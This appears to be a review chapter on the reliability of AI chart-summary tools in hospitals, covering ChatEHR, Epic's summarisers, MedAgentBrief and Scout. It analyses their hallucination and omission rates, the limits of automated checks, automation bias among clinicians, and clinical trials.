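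This survey counts a hospital as a user whether one ward has the tool or all of them do, so the percentages don't measure how many summaries clinicians read. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026), which argues for independent testing, reports that Epic's chart summariser is used more than 16 million times a month. Epic's record system is used by 53% of the surveyed hospitals. If one summary in 10,000 contained a serious error, 16 million summaries would include 1,600 with serious errors.

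Many hospitals also depend on a single supplier. Richwine and colleagues found that 67% of hospitals that generate discharge summaries with AI use only the tool that comes with their record system. A flaw in one company's prompt could therefore affect patients in many hospitals at once. Training hasn't kept up either. In *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report*, Pennic (2026) describes a survey in which 75% of clinicians who use Epic's software lacked guidance on its AI.

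*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that answers questions using retrieval and the open-weight model Qwen3-235B (2025). In the first five months of hospital-wide use, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it.

### How ChatEHR reads a record

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on ChatEHR, a chat window inside Stanford's hospital record system. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians on 9 September 2025. By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had watched the training video and become regular users, and about 100 of them used it on any given day.

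ChatEHR prepares a record in four steps:

1. The clinician chooses which kinds of data to include and how far back to go.
2. The software collects the data, mostly in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. Some items, such as referral records, stay in their original form.
3. It counts the tokens and picks a model that suits a record of that size.
4. If the record exceeds the model's context window, the software splits it into parts, sends them to the model in parallel and combines the answers.

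Only about 35% of queries contained fewer than 120,000 tokens. The tool processed 19 billion tokens in 23,000 sessions, an average of more than 800,000 per session. A session with several questions may count the same record more than once, however. The largest records reach 20 million tokens. Records of 30,000 tokens, like those in the pregnancy benchmark, are therefore far shorter than most of the records Stanford's clinicians ask about.

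Splitting a record causes more trouble for some questions than for others. To find a patient's highest creatinine, the software can take the highest value from each part and keep the largest. A phase comparison is harder. Suppose the software splits the ibuprofen patient's record after visit 2, and her doctor asks whether the drug harmed her kidneys. The first part contains two normal results and a new prescription. The second contains a kidney injury, a stopped drug and a partial recovery, but no normal result to compare them with. The combined answer will be right only if each partial answer happens to include what the other lacks. Shah and colleagues don't report how often the software split a record, or whether answers contained more errors when it did.

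The first step can also cause omissions. A doctor who selects only the past year may exclude the visit at which a colleague stopped a drug. ChatEHR's instructions tell the model to abstain in such cases and to explain that the information may lie outside the chosen period. But a doctor who asks for a general summary hasn't asked about the missing visit, so the model has no obvious reason to abstain.

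Including more data can help. One pilot user still had no clear diagnosis for a tumour in a lymph node after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis of a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma in records from outside Stanford, and specialists then confirmed it. The tool succeeded at locating information, but only because it had the outside records, which clinicians include in more than half of sessions.

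### Unsupported claims in ChatEHR's summaries

Summaries are the most common request, at about 30% of queries. Shah and colleagues took a 10% sample of conversations from the first twelve weeks and ran an automated check on the 719 summaries in it. The check found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies). In July 2025, during the pilot, the same check found 2.49 per summary in a sample of 447. Shah and colleagues don't name the models that wrote the summaries, so these rates describe the tool as it was in 2025, not any particular model.

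The errors were unevenly spread across the 719 summaries. Half had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged between 3.7 and 4.7. A doctor could read several summaries with at most one error, begin to trust the tool, and then get one with four or five.

The researchers also read pilot summaries themselves and found four main kinds of error. The table illustrates each with invented examples about the ibuprofen patient.

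| Kind of error | Example | Operation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order of events | "Started ibuprofen after her kidney injury" | Phase comparison and summarising change |
| Confused numbers | "Creatinine 1.4 at visit 3" | Locating, and any aggregating that uses the number |
| Action credited to the wrong person | "The patient stopped ibuprofen herself" | None exactly, though locating is closest |
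| Wrong care plan inferred | "Under investigation for heart disease" | None exactly, though summarising change is closest |

Temporal errors, the first kind, can reverse the apparent cause of an illness. The third kind may arise because doctors often describe each other's work in their notes, and other doctors then copy those descriptions. In Stanford's example of the fourth kind, a summary presented a lung investigation as a heart investigation. If the notes list a series of tests without stating their purpose, the model has to infer it.

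Shah and colleagues don't give a count for each kind of error, so it's unclear which is the most common. They list handling time and attributing facts as unsolved problems, and they plan to add citations that link each fact to its place in the record.

Nobody has measured the error rate for the other 70% of queries in the same way. These include direct questions such as whether a patient has had recent chemotherapy. Users who rated their results approved of 77.3% of answers to questions and 67.3% of summaries. This gap would fit the benchmark finding that locating facts is easier than combining them, but only about 5% of users gave any ratings.

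Two earlier Stanford pilots, from 2024, also suggest that the length of the record isn't the main difficulty. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, a model summarised a year of notes for each of 29 patients, and two thirds of the summaries were usable. In the other pilot, a model drafted summaries of a single nursing shift from charted measurements, drugs and test results, and only one eighth were usable. The nursing summaries may have been worse because the prompt was weaker, and the team concluded that it needed a lot more work, or because tables of measurements are hard to turn into a narrative.

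### How an automated check counts errors

ChatEHR's check adapts VeriFact, a method for comparing generated text with a patient's record. Checks of this kind split a summary into small claims. The sentence "creatinine rose to 1.7 on ibuprofen and has settled at 1.3" contains three: that creatinine reached 1.7, that the patient was taking ibuprofen at the time, and that creatinine is now 1.3. Software searches the record for passages related to each claim, and a language model decides whether they support it.

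Stanford's version works with blocks of text instead of separating the claims first:

1. The software cuts both the summary and the record into overlapping blocks of 500 characters, or roughly 80 words.
2. For each block of the summary, it finds up to 200 blocks of the record with the most similar meaning.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) decides whether those 200 blocks support every clinically relevant fact in the summary block. If they don't, it explains why in a sentence or two.
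4. A second prompt turns the explanations into a list of hallucinations and inaccuracies.

The checking model can raise false alarms because it receives only 200 blocks of the record, which hold at most 100,000 characters. The Stanford patients sampled by Cahoon and colleagues had an average of 1.57 million characters of notes, and for a record of that size the model receives only about 6% of the text. If the supporting sentence is elsewhere, a true claim looks like a hallucination. Copied-forward text makes this more likely, because many of the 200 blocks may be copies of one another.

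A fact counts as unsupported if a reader would need outside knowledge to infer it, so the check may reject a sensible medical conclusion that no note states outright. A block boundary can also separate a number from its date or a drug from the words "stopped at visit 3".

The same check will miss some real errors. It may accept an outdated claim if copied-forward text still supports it, and the explanation for a block with three mistakes may mention only one. Like other checks that start from the summary, it doesn't count omissions.

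Shah and colleagues don't report what share of the flagged claims were false alarms. That share was about 85% in the audit of psychiatric summaries described earlier, and more than half in a review of flagged claims from Duke's Scout. If ChatEHR's check had the same false-alarm rate as the psychiatric audit, the 2.33 flagged claims per summary would include only about 0.35 real errors, or roughly one in every three summaries. The two checks differ, so this isn't an estimate, but it illustrates how far the published rate could be from the true one. Comparing ChatEHR's own rates over time is safer, if the check stays the same and clinicians keep asking for similar summaries.

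### Epic's inpatient summaries

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues found a much higher rate when they evaluated IP Insights, Epic's summary tool for hospital patients. They released the evaluation as a preprint in August 2026, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the results. The tool produced 706 summaries during 445 patient encounters in a seven-hospital system. The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into single facts. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five, then ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations.

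The average summary contained about 60 facts, so the detector flagged about seven in each. Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one fact in eight, but the validation does not support a claim that strong.

The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 facts in the five validation summaries and disagreed on nine. High agreement is easy to reach when most facts are correct. If 12% of facts are hallucinations, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with the physicians 88% of the time. The kind of disagreement matters more than the agreement rate. If all nine were false alarms and the detector made the same errors at the same rate throughout the larger set, the true hallucination rate would be about 8.7%. If all nine were missed hallucinations, it would be about 14.8%.

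The real uncertainty is wider, because five summaries are too few to represent 671. Facts in the same summary tend to go wrong together, for instance when the tool misreads one date and misplaces everything that happened that day. A single harder case among the five could have changed the agreement by several points. The validation makes it plausible that unsupported claims were common, perhaps around a tenth of all facts, but it's too weak to justify reporting the rate to a decimal place or to show that this tool is worse than another hospital's.

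The evaluation also found that the tool used a mean of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Yesil Science describes this as ignoring more than 94% of the record, but doesn't explain how the researchers decided that a note was "used". They may have counted all the notes that the software gave to the model, or only those that the summary cited, in which case the model could have read many more.

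The meaning of the 5.8% figure also depends on which notes the researchers counted as "available." If they counted a patient's whole record, which averages 436 notes at Stanford, 5.8% would be about 25 notes, which might be enough for a useful account of the current stay. If they counted only notes from the current stay, the tool would have skipped nearly everything written about the current illness.

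Many unused notes probably didn't matter, since about half the text in such records is copied or templated. Some selection is also justified because the tool isn't meant to retell a patient's whole history. According to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, Inpatient Insights analyses "recent patient data" and highlights important updates. But a single older note, such as the one from visit 3 that stopped the ibuprofen, can matter a great deal.

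To find out whether the unused notes mattered, researchers would have to look for important facts that appear only in those notes and check how many belonged in the summary. A system such as OmitEHR could suggest possible facts for clinicians to judge.

An earlier Epic tool lost facts in two ways. Kahl and colleagues had ten physicians test it in August and September 2024, when it ran on the original GPT-4 (2023) and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its reply. In comments on 147 summaries, the physicians complained of missing information 46 times, the token limit 27 times and hallucinations five times. One wrote that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. Another summary left out a kidney transplant assessment even though the tool had summarised the note containing it. A larger context window can let the tool read more notes, but it does not stop the tool from leaving out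 facts in the notes it reads.

The current tool also gave different summaries when it was rerun. Of 385 regenerated pairs, 32.7% had identical wording and 37.9% had the same meaning. The same-meaning test is strict for a text with 60 facts, because a pair fails if one fact is added or dropped. If each fact independently had a 98.4% chance of reappearing, only about 38% of pairs would match, even though the summaries would typically differ by a single fact.

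That calculation is probably too favorable to the tool. Pairs with identical wording necessarily have the same meaning, which leaves only 5.2% of pairs in which the wording changed but the meaning didn't. When the wording changed, the content changed too in about 92% of cases. New notes arriving between the two runs could explain the differences. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends testing consistency with identical inputs for this reason, but Yesil Science doesn't mention whether the inputs were identical here. If they were, two doctors who opened the same chart could have read different accounts of the patient.

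In the evaluation's survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. If roughly a tenth of the facts are unsupported, it's worrying that nearly half of the clinicians would check so little. Yesil Science instead treats the 45.9% figure as a sign of distrust.

### Stanford's drafts of the hospital course

Doctors who have treated a patient can notice omissions that an automated check can't. Stanford relied on such doctors in a ten-week pilot that began on 1 August 2025, and *JAMA Network Open* published the results in May 2026. Every morning, the 11 physicians on one hospital unit received an email with draft discharge summaries for their patients (Stanford University, 2026). Each draft had a sentence on why the patient had come in, an overview of the stay, and a section on each diagnosis. The physicians were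 free to ignore the drafts.

MedAgentBrief, the software that produced the drafts, used Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TechTarget, the model first wrote a draft from the admission history and the latest note. It then worked through the notes in date order, revising and cross-checking the draft, and added citations to reduce hallucinations.

epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the pilot covered 384 discharges and that physicians used the generated text in 57% of their final summaries. Physicians also gave detailed feedback on the safety of 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. With 100 drafts, chance could explain the difference between 25% and 20%, but not the gap between either figure and 2%.

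Some of the missing items were not in the model's input, so even a model that read its input perfectly would have omitted them. The software wrote the drafts around midnight, so they could not include a scan, a change of dose or a new symptom from the day the patient went home. The model also received only the physicians' notes, so it had no access to test results in the laboratory system that no physician had written down.

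The pilot's 25% therefore combines failures of the model with failures of timing and data supply. A hospital can avoid many of the timing and data failures by letting doctors request a fresh draft just before discharge and by giving the model the structured data as well. Neither step would help when the model leaves out a fact that was already in its input.

The figures from the three tools look very different when placed side by side.

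| | ChatEHR summaries | Epic's inpatient summaries | Stanford's hospital-course drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked for errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro | An automated detector | The patients' own physicians |
| Hallucinations | 0.73 per summary | About 7 flagged facts per summary | In 2% of drafts |
| Inaccuracies | 1.60 per summary | No separate figure | In 20% of drafts |
| Omissions | Not counted | No figure | In 25% of drafts |

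At face value, Epic's tool hallucinated hundreds of times as often as MedAgentBrief. MedAgentBrief's citations may well have helped, but differences between the products probably don't explain so large a gap. A detector checks every fact and flags anything it can't match, while a physician reading a draft before a ward round notices what seems wrong or important, and probably doesn't flag a doubtful detail from the second day of the stay. The automated rates are therefore probably too high, and the physicians' rate for hallucinations too low.

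The physicians may also have undercounted omissions, since they apparently had no software such as OmitEHR to point out missing facts. The 100 drafts are only about a quarter of the total, so they may not be typical. Physicians may have been more likely to comment on a draft with an irritating mistake, or may have skipped the feedback form on the busiest days.

### Relying on users to report errors

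Hospitals often monitor their tools through voluntary user ratings and comments, which cover only a small part of the tools' output. At Stanford, 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries with an inpatient chart-summary tool over two months and commented on 124 of them, according to *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*. Yuksel received less feedback after the European assistant expanded from a pilot to the whole hospital, and concluded that routine use discourages people from reporting problems.

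A simple rating can also hide an omission. Physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues rated 133 of 208 summaries as positive, but in some of those cases they also described a serious gap in a comment. In one comment, a physician noted that the summary called a patient's heart valve narrowing moderate, although a cardiologist had assessed it as severe. A physician who gave that summary a thumbs-up for being clear and well organised, without commenting, would have left no record of the problem.

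The same difficulty affects tools that screen patients instead of summarising their records. ChatEHR also runs fixed tasks in the background, one of which looks for hospital patients who may be suited to hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions they gave feedback on. But that feedback covers only patients the software flagged, so it can't show how many suitable patients were missed. Shah and colleagues also keep a set of cases with clinician-checked answers, which they rerun whenever a model changes. These cases can show such misses if they include suitable patients whom the software failed to flag.

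## Trials of how clinicians work and decide with AI summaries

A fact missing from a summary harms a patient only if several other things also go wrong. Counting omissions therefore shows how often harm could follow, but not how often patients are actually harmed. That also depends on what clinicians do with the summary, and since 2025 researchers have run trials that cover some of the steps between omission and harm.

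### From a missing fact to a harmed patient

Suppose the patient with six creatinine results has back pain again at visit 6 and sees a doctor who has never met her. She could come to harm in four steps:

1. The fact is missing. The summary reads "creatinine 1.3, stable" and leaves out the kidney injury at visit 3 and the ibuprofen that probably caused it.
2. The doctor doesn't know to look for it. A slightly raised result that isn't changing seems to need no explanation, and nothing in the summary points to visit 3.
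3. A decision depends on it. The doctor prescribes naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller of the same class as ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys in the same way. If the patient had come about a mole, the omission would have made no difference.
4. No later check catches the mistake. The pharmacist sees no warning about this class of drug, the patient doesn't realise that naproxen resembles ibuprofen, and nobody repeats the blood test for months.

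The outdated medication list from visit 5 could help here. Because it still includes ibuprofen, the prescribing software may warn that the patient now has two anti-inflammatory drugs. If she says she stopped ibuprofen long ago, the doctor will probably dismiss the warning. But the doctor may also ask why she stopped, which could prevent the injury.

The chance of harm is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. In the Stanford pilot, physicians reported omissions in 25% of drafts. Suppose that doctors fail to look for the missing fact 80% of the time, that it matters to the decision 2% of the time, and that later checks miss a quarter of the resulting mistakes. The chance of harm is then 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.001, or one summary in a thousand. Only the 25% comes from a study. If the missing fact mattered to 0.2% of decisions instead of 2%,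 the chance would be one in ten thousand.

Even a reliable figure would not show how much harm the tool adds. A doctor with little time and no summary might read only the last two notes and also prescribe naproxen, so a fair trial also needs clinicians who work without the tool.

### Editing under time pressure at NYU Langone

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested what happens when busy doctors correct a draft. They selected 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 and limited them to stays of four to eight days, partly to fit the models' context windows. Each admission had two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by the patient's doctors and one drafted by Epic's tool using GPT-3.5 (2023) and GPT-4 (2023).

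Ten resident doctors edited these texts without knowing which were the AI drafts. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. The table gives the averages.

| | AI draft | Physician's text |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of the text changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters changed | 617 | 782 |
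| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

The share changed is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer of the two. The AI drafts were longer, which lowers their percentage, and the difference in the raw number of characters changed could be due to chance. The clearest difference is that residents added almost twice as much to the physicians' texts, so those texts probably had more gaps that a resident could notice after ten minutes with the record.

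Less editing may mean that a draft was better, or that it read so smoothly that the residents questioned less of it. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, again without knowing their origin. They rated the edited AI drafts as more complete, by 3 points on a scale from −10 to 10. But they found more unsupported content in the edited AI draft in 52 of 200 comparisons, more in the edited physician's text in 19, and no difference in the other 129.

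Of the 52 differences, 43 were slight. Two physicians rated each pair, and the analysis treats their ratings as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. But even if the counts were halved, to about 26 against 10, the result would be unlikely to arise by chance. Some errors evidently survived the residents' editing, but the senior physicians never rated the unedited drafts, so nobody knows how many the residents removed.

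The senior physicians attributed many of the errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues trace the wrong order to the way the tool worked around small context windows. GPT-3.5 summarised each note, GPT-4 combined these into a summary of each day, and GPT-4 then listed what had changed from one day to the next. The final draft came mostly from those lists. Newer models can read far more text at once and don't need this workaround, so it should no longer be a common cause of temporal errors.

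The finding on completeness is also narrow, because the study judged how thoroughly a text covered why the patient came in, what treatment they received and how they were at discharge. A text can cover all three and still lack a fact that the next doctor needs. At least one of the study's authors worked for Epic.

### Why London and Dutch reviewers disagreed on completeness

The AI drafts at NYU Langone were more complete than the physicians' texts, but in the UCSF and Dutch comparisons they were less complete. A larger London study, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026), found the AI drafts more complete, as at NYU Langone. It used GPT-4o-mini (2024), a small model even when it was new, and covered 1,294 hospital stays at five sites. About half the stays had the original clinician's summary and the rest had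 an AI draft.

Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries reviewed AI drafts and clinicians' summaries without knowing who had written them. They approved 92% of the AI drafts with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries, according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the AI drafts scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For plans after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

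The quality of the doctors' summaries probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. Reviewers in the Dutch comparison trusted almost all the doctors' summaries, but the London reviewers would have wanted more than minor changes to nearly a third of the doctors' summaries they read. A tool will look safer in a hospital where the existing summaries are poor, even if it makes as many errors there.

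The London result is good evidence that a cheap model can outperform hurried doctors on short stays (the median was three days). Reviewers judged the drafts afterwards, and no doctor edited one during a shift or treated a patient based on one, so the result doesn't show what happens in use. More than a quarter of the AI drafts scored 3 or higher for potential harm. That score combines missing and incorrect information, so it can't show how much of the risk comes from omissions.

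### What emergency doctors correct and what they leave

Two studies in emergency departments tracked whether individual errors remained after editing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six South Korean physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 patients, both by hand and by editing an AI draft. An audit of the 50 drafts found one hallucination, a claim that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

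The audit also found six drafts with an omission. Of the 36 notes that physicians wrote by hand for these patients, without the draft, 21 left out the same item and 15 included it. The researchers conclude that the omitted items were of low importance, which is reasonable, but most of the physicians may instead have overlooked them. The best test of editing would be to count how many physicians put the item back when they started from a draft that lacked it.

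Overall, editing seems to have made the drafts slightly less complete. Average completeness scores in the urgent-care journal JUCM were 4.03 out of 5 for the handwritten notes, 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.23 for the edited ones. The residents at NYU Langone also removed about twice as many characters from the AI drafts as they added, and deleting text can't restore facts that a draft left out.

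*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), an October 2026 trial, gives more detail on what editors notice. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Their doctors either assembled the discharge documents from standard templates or edited drafts by an open-weight model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

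Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. The exact rates are uncertain with numbers this small, but the difference between them is too large to put down to chance. A plausible reason is that doctors easily notice a false addition about a child they have just treated, while a wrong expansion looks like ordinary medical language and replaces something they expect to see.

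None of the 117 final records had an error that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. With only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of such errors with AI assistance could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups.

Yesil recommends that hospitals compare unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that doctors missed. This would work for wrong abbreviations, but not for omissions unless someone also reads the source record, because a fact missing from both versions won't show up as a difference.

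The doctors in these studies had also either treated the patient or just spent time with the case, so they could compare the draft with what they already knew. The doctor at visit 6 can't do this, because that doctor first learns about the patient from the summary.

### Faster searches with Scout

The trial of Duke's tool, Scout, comes closer to that situation because its participants did not know the patients. In Gao, Balu and colleagues' *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, in random order. Scout searches notes, test results and uploaded documents, then writes an answer that links each claim to its source. The paper's main text doesn't name the model Scout uses.

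A typical task took 9.7 minutes without Scout and 6.0 minutes with it, a reduction of 37.6% (plausible range 31% to 44%). The time with Scout includes writing the request and waiting for the answer. Participants reported less mental effort with Scout but no significant change in frustration, and they thought they had done the tasks slightly less well.

Other evidence on time is more limited. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports modest time savings and lower burnout among physicians in the Stanford pilot. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chart Summaries Cut Radiologist Workloads*, says radiologists saved 17% of their time with no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but names no study, so readers can't judge how either result was measured.

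To check that working faster didn't lower quality, senior physicians scored every completed task from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had used Scout. The trial used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Gao and colleagues set the margin at half a point.

| | Average difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
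|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

No interval extends below −0.5, so Scout passed on all three measures. The average quality of the work almost certainly did not fall by as much as half a point, and completeness probably improved.

But an average can hide rare, serious failures. The interval for accuracy includes a fall of 0.2 points, which could happen if one output in 35 dropped by seven points, from excellent to nearly useless, and the others didn't change. The completeness score could also hide bad omissions, because the average would still rise by 0.84 if 97 outputs in 100 gained a point and three lost more than four. Participants completed only about 100 cases with Scout, and more than a third of samples that size would contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 100 cases.

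Each specialty had a single evaluator, who had also designed the task and chosen patients they knew. Someone who knows the patient is more likely to notice that an important fact is missing. But with only one evaluator per specialty, readers cannot tell how far the scores depend on one person's idea of a complete answer. The researchers did standardise the format of the outputs, which should have helped to keep the evaluators from guessing who had used Scout.

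The tasks made omissions easier to avoid because participants followed a fixed template, such as a form for a meeting about a patient's cancer treatment. Readers can see that earlier treatments are missing when the box for them is empty, whereas nothing in "creatinine 1.3, stable" shows that something has been left out. Scout's good result on completeness may therefore not extend to open-ended requests for a summary. Such requests were common in the three-month pilot, where 54% of 6,641 queries involved broad summaries or chart review.

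About a fifth of the pilot queries concerned patterns over time. Gao and colleagues explain that when a user asks how a drug affected a test result, Scout can first find when doctors ordered the drug and then search for results from the relevant period. That is the right order for comparing phases of treatment, but Gao and colleagues report no separate score for such questions.

### The audit of Scout's automated error flags

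Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 (2025) check Scout's outputs for all 70 patient cases in the trial. GPT-4.1 flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, and found neither in 47 outputs. The researchers checked every claim in five outputs by hand to see whether the flags were right.

GPT-4.1 had divided these outputs into 187 claims and flagged 17. The record supported 11 of the 17. In several cases GPT-4.1 had missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly, and in others it had mistaken a fair paraphrase for an error. Of the remaining six claims, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four, about 2% of all the claims, were real errors. They included outdated statements that newer notes contradicted, the same type of mistake as reporting that the patient still takes ibuprofen.

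All 170 claims that GPT-4.1 had accepted were supported. If that holds more widely, an automated check like this could work as a first filter, with people reviewing only what it flags. But five outputs are too few to rely on, and the audit covered only claims that Scout made. The researchers leave a proper analysis of omissions to future work.

### Wrong advice and missing facts

Some experiments have measured decisions directly by giving clinicians advice the researchers knew was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o (2024) as well as their usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted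 errors in the recommendations for three cases.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The score covers all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases with planted errors, it lowered them by about 28 points on those cases. The share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct was 18 points lower with the flawed advice, after adjustment.

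This is strong evidence of automation bias, since the physicians had training and were free to ignore the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

A study of mammograms found an even larger effect. As the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes it, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Experience helped, but hospitals can't rely on senior staff alone to catch such errors. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product, and clinicians might become more wary of a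 real tool that was wrong this often.

Both experiments tested wrong advice, so their figures can't be applied directly to omissions, which affect decisions differently. A wrong diagnosis on the screen pushes the doctor towards a particular mistake, but it can also prompt a second look if it conflicts with what the doctor knows. A missing fact has neither effect, so the doctor at visit 6 falls back on her own habits. If she always asks about kidney trouble before prescribing an anti-inflammatory drug, the omission will do no harm.

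Omissions may be harder to catch than other errors. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check independently. Checking that a summary omits nothing important is especially hard because it requires reading the record. However, in the experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

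A trial could settle much of this with cases like the ibuprofen patient's. One group of doctors would get a summary that mentions the kidney injury, another would get the same summary without it, and a third would get only the record. The researchers would count how many in each group prescribed naproxen and how many opened the note from visit 3. The trial wouldn't need to be large. If 10% prescribed naproxen when the summary mentioned the injury and 30% when it didn't, about 62 doctors per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

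### What source links can and can't reveal

Many tools now link each statement in a summary to its source in the record. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested an unusually precise version in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*. When a clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it with the matching sentence highlighted.

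The software scores how similar in meaning the summary sentence is to each sentence in the note, picks the closest match, and labels it "verified" if the score is at least 0.70. The 46 medical students and doctors who tried it on two invented patients rated its usability at 86 out of 100. Several said they normally had to scroll through a whole note to find where a statement came from.

These links make a summary's statements quicker to check, and a doctor is more likely to check something if it takes one click. But the study measured how easy the links were to use, not whether they helped clinicians find more errors. Similarity is also a weak test of whether the record supports a statement, since the copied medication list at visit 5 would probably cause "She takes ibuprofen" to be labeled "verified". One author was from Abstractive Health, a company that appears to work on such summaries.

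Each sentence in this system also came from a single note, so one link was enough to check it. A statement such as "creatinine rose on ibuprofen and partly recovered after she stopped" depends on notes from at least three visits. A doctor checking it would need links to all of them and would still have to judge whether together they support the conclusion.

Like automated checks that start from the summary, links can't reveal an omission. If the doctor at visit 6 clicks on "creatinine 1.3, stable", the software opens a note with a creatinine of 1.3. The numbers match, so she may trust the summary more. She would find the kidney injury only by luck, for instance if the note mentioned it nearby.

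Other displays would help more with this patient. A graph of all her creatinine results would show the jump to 1.7 at a glance and give the doctor a reason to open the note from visit 3. It wouldn't explain the jump or show facts recorded only in free text. For those facts, a tool could list statements that look important but are missing from the summary, as OmitEHR does, or at least show which notes it processed.

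### The outpatient trial and the search for harm

The largest of the randomised trials is at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Syfrah (2026) reproduces its registry entry, NCT07438743. The plan was to randomly assign 284 outpatient clinicians to work with or without Epic's chart summary tool for 90 days, starting in late February 2026. The entry, last updated in March 2026, contains no results. It gives 1 May as the completion date, only 67 days after the start, so if the trial kept to its 90-day plan, the final measurements must have come later.

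The tool summarises at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters, about 1.5% of the text in the average Stanford record. By default it picks recent notes, although a clinician can choose others. A patient who sees several specialists can easily have 30 notes in a year, so a tool with this limit would leave out an older kidney injury no matter how good its model was.

The trial's main outcome is how demanding clinicians find preparing for a visit. Other outcomes include time spent in the record, satisfaction and clinicians' own view of how well they prepare. These are sensible things to measure before a hospital buys a tool, but the trial could show a clear benefit on all of them even if some patients received the wrong drug. The researchers planned to collect no information about individual patients for the main outcome.

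None of the trials described here reports a patient injured because a summary left something out. This is weak reassurance, because all of them were too small to find such a case. If omissions harmed one patient in every 10,000 summaries, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Hospitals produce that many summaries very quickly, but they would struggle to connect an injury to one of them. According to the registry entry, UCLA's summaries are not stored in the patient's chart. If the patient's kidneys failed after she took naproxen, an investigator would find the prescription, the blood tests and the note from visit 3. But nothing in the record would show that the doctor had read "creatinine 1.3, stable" in a summary, so the doctor would appear not to have read the notes.
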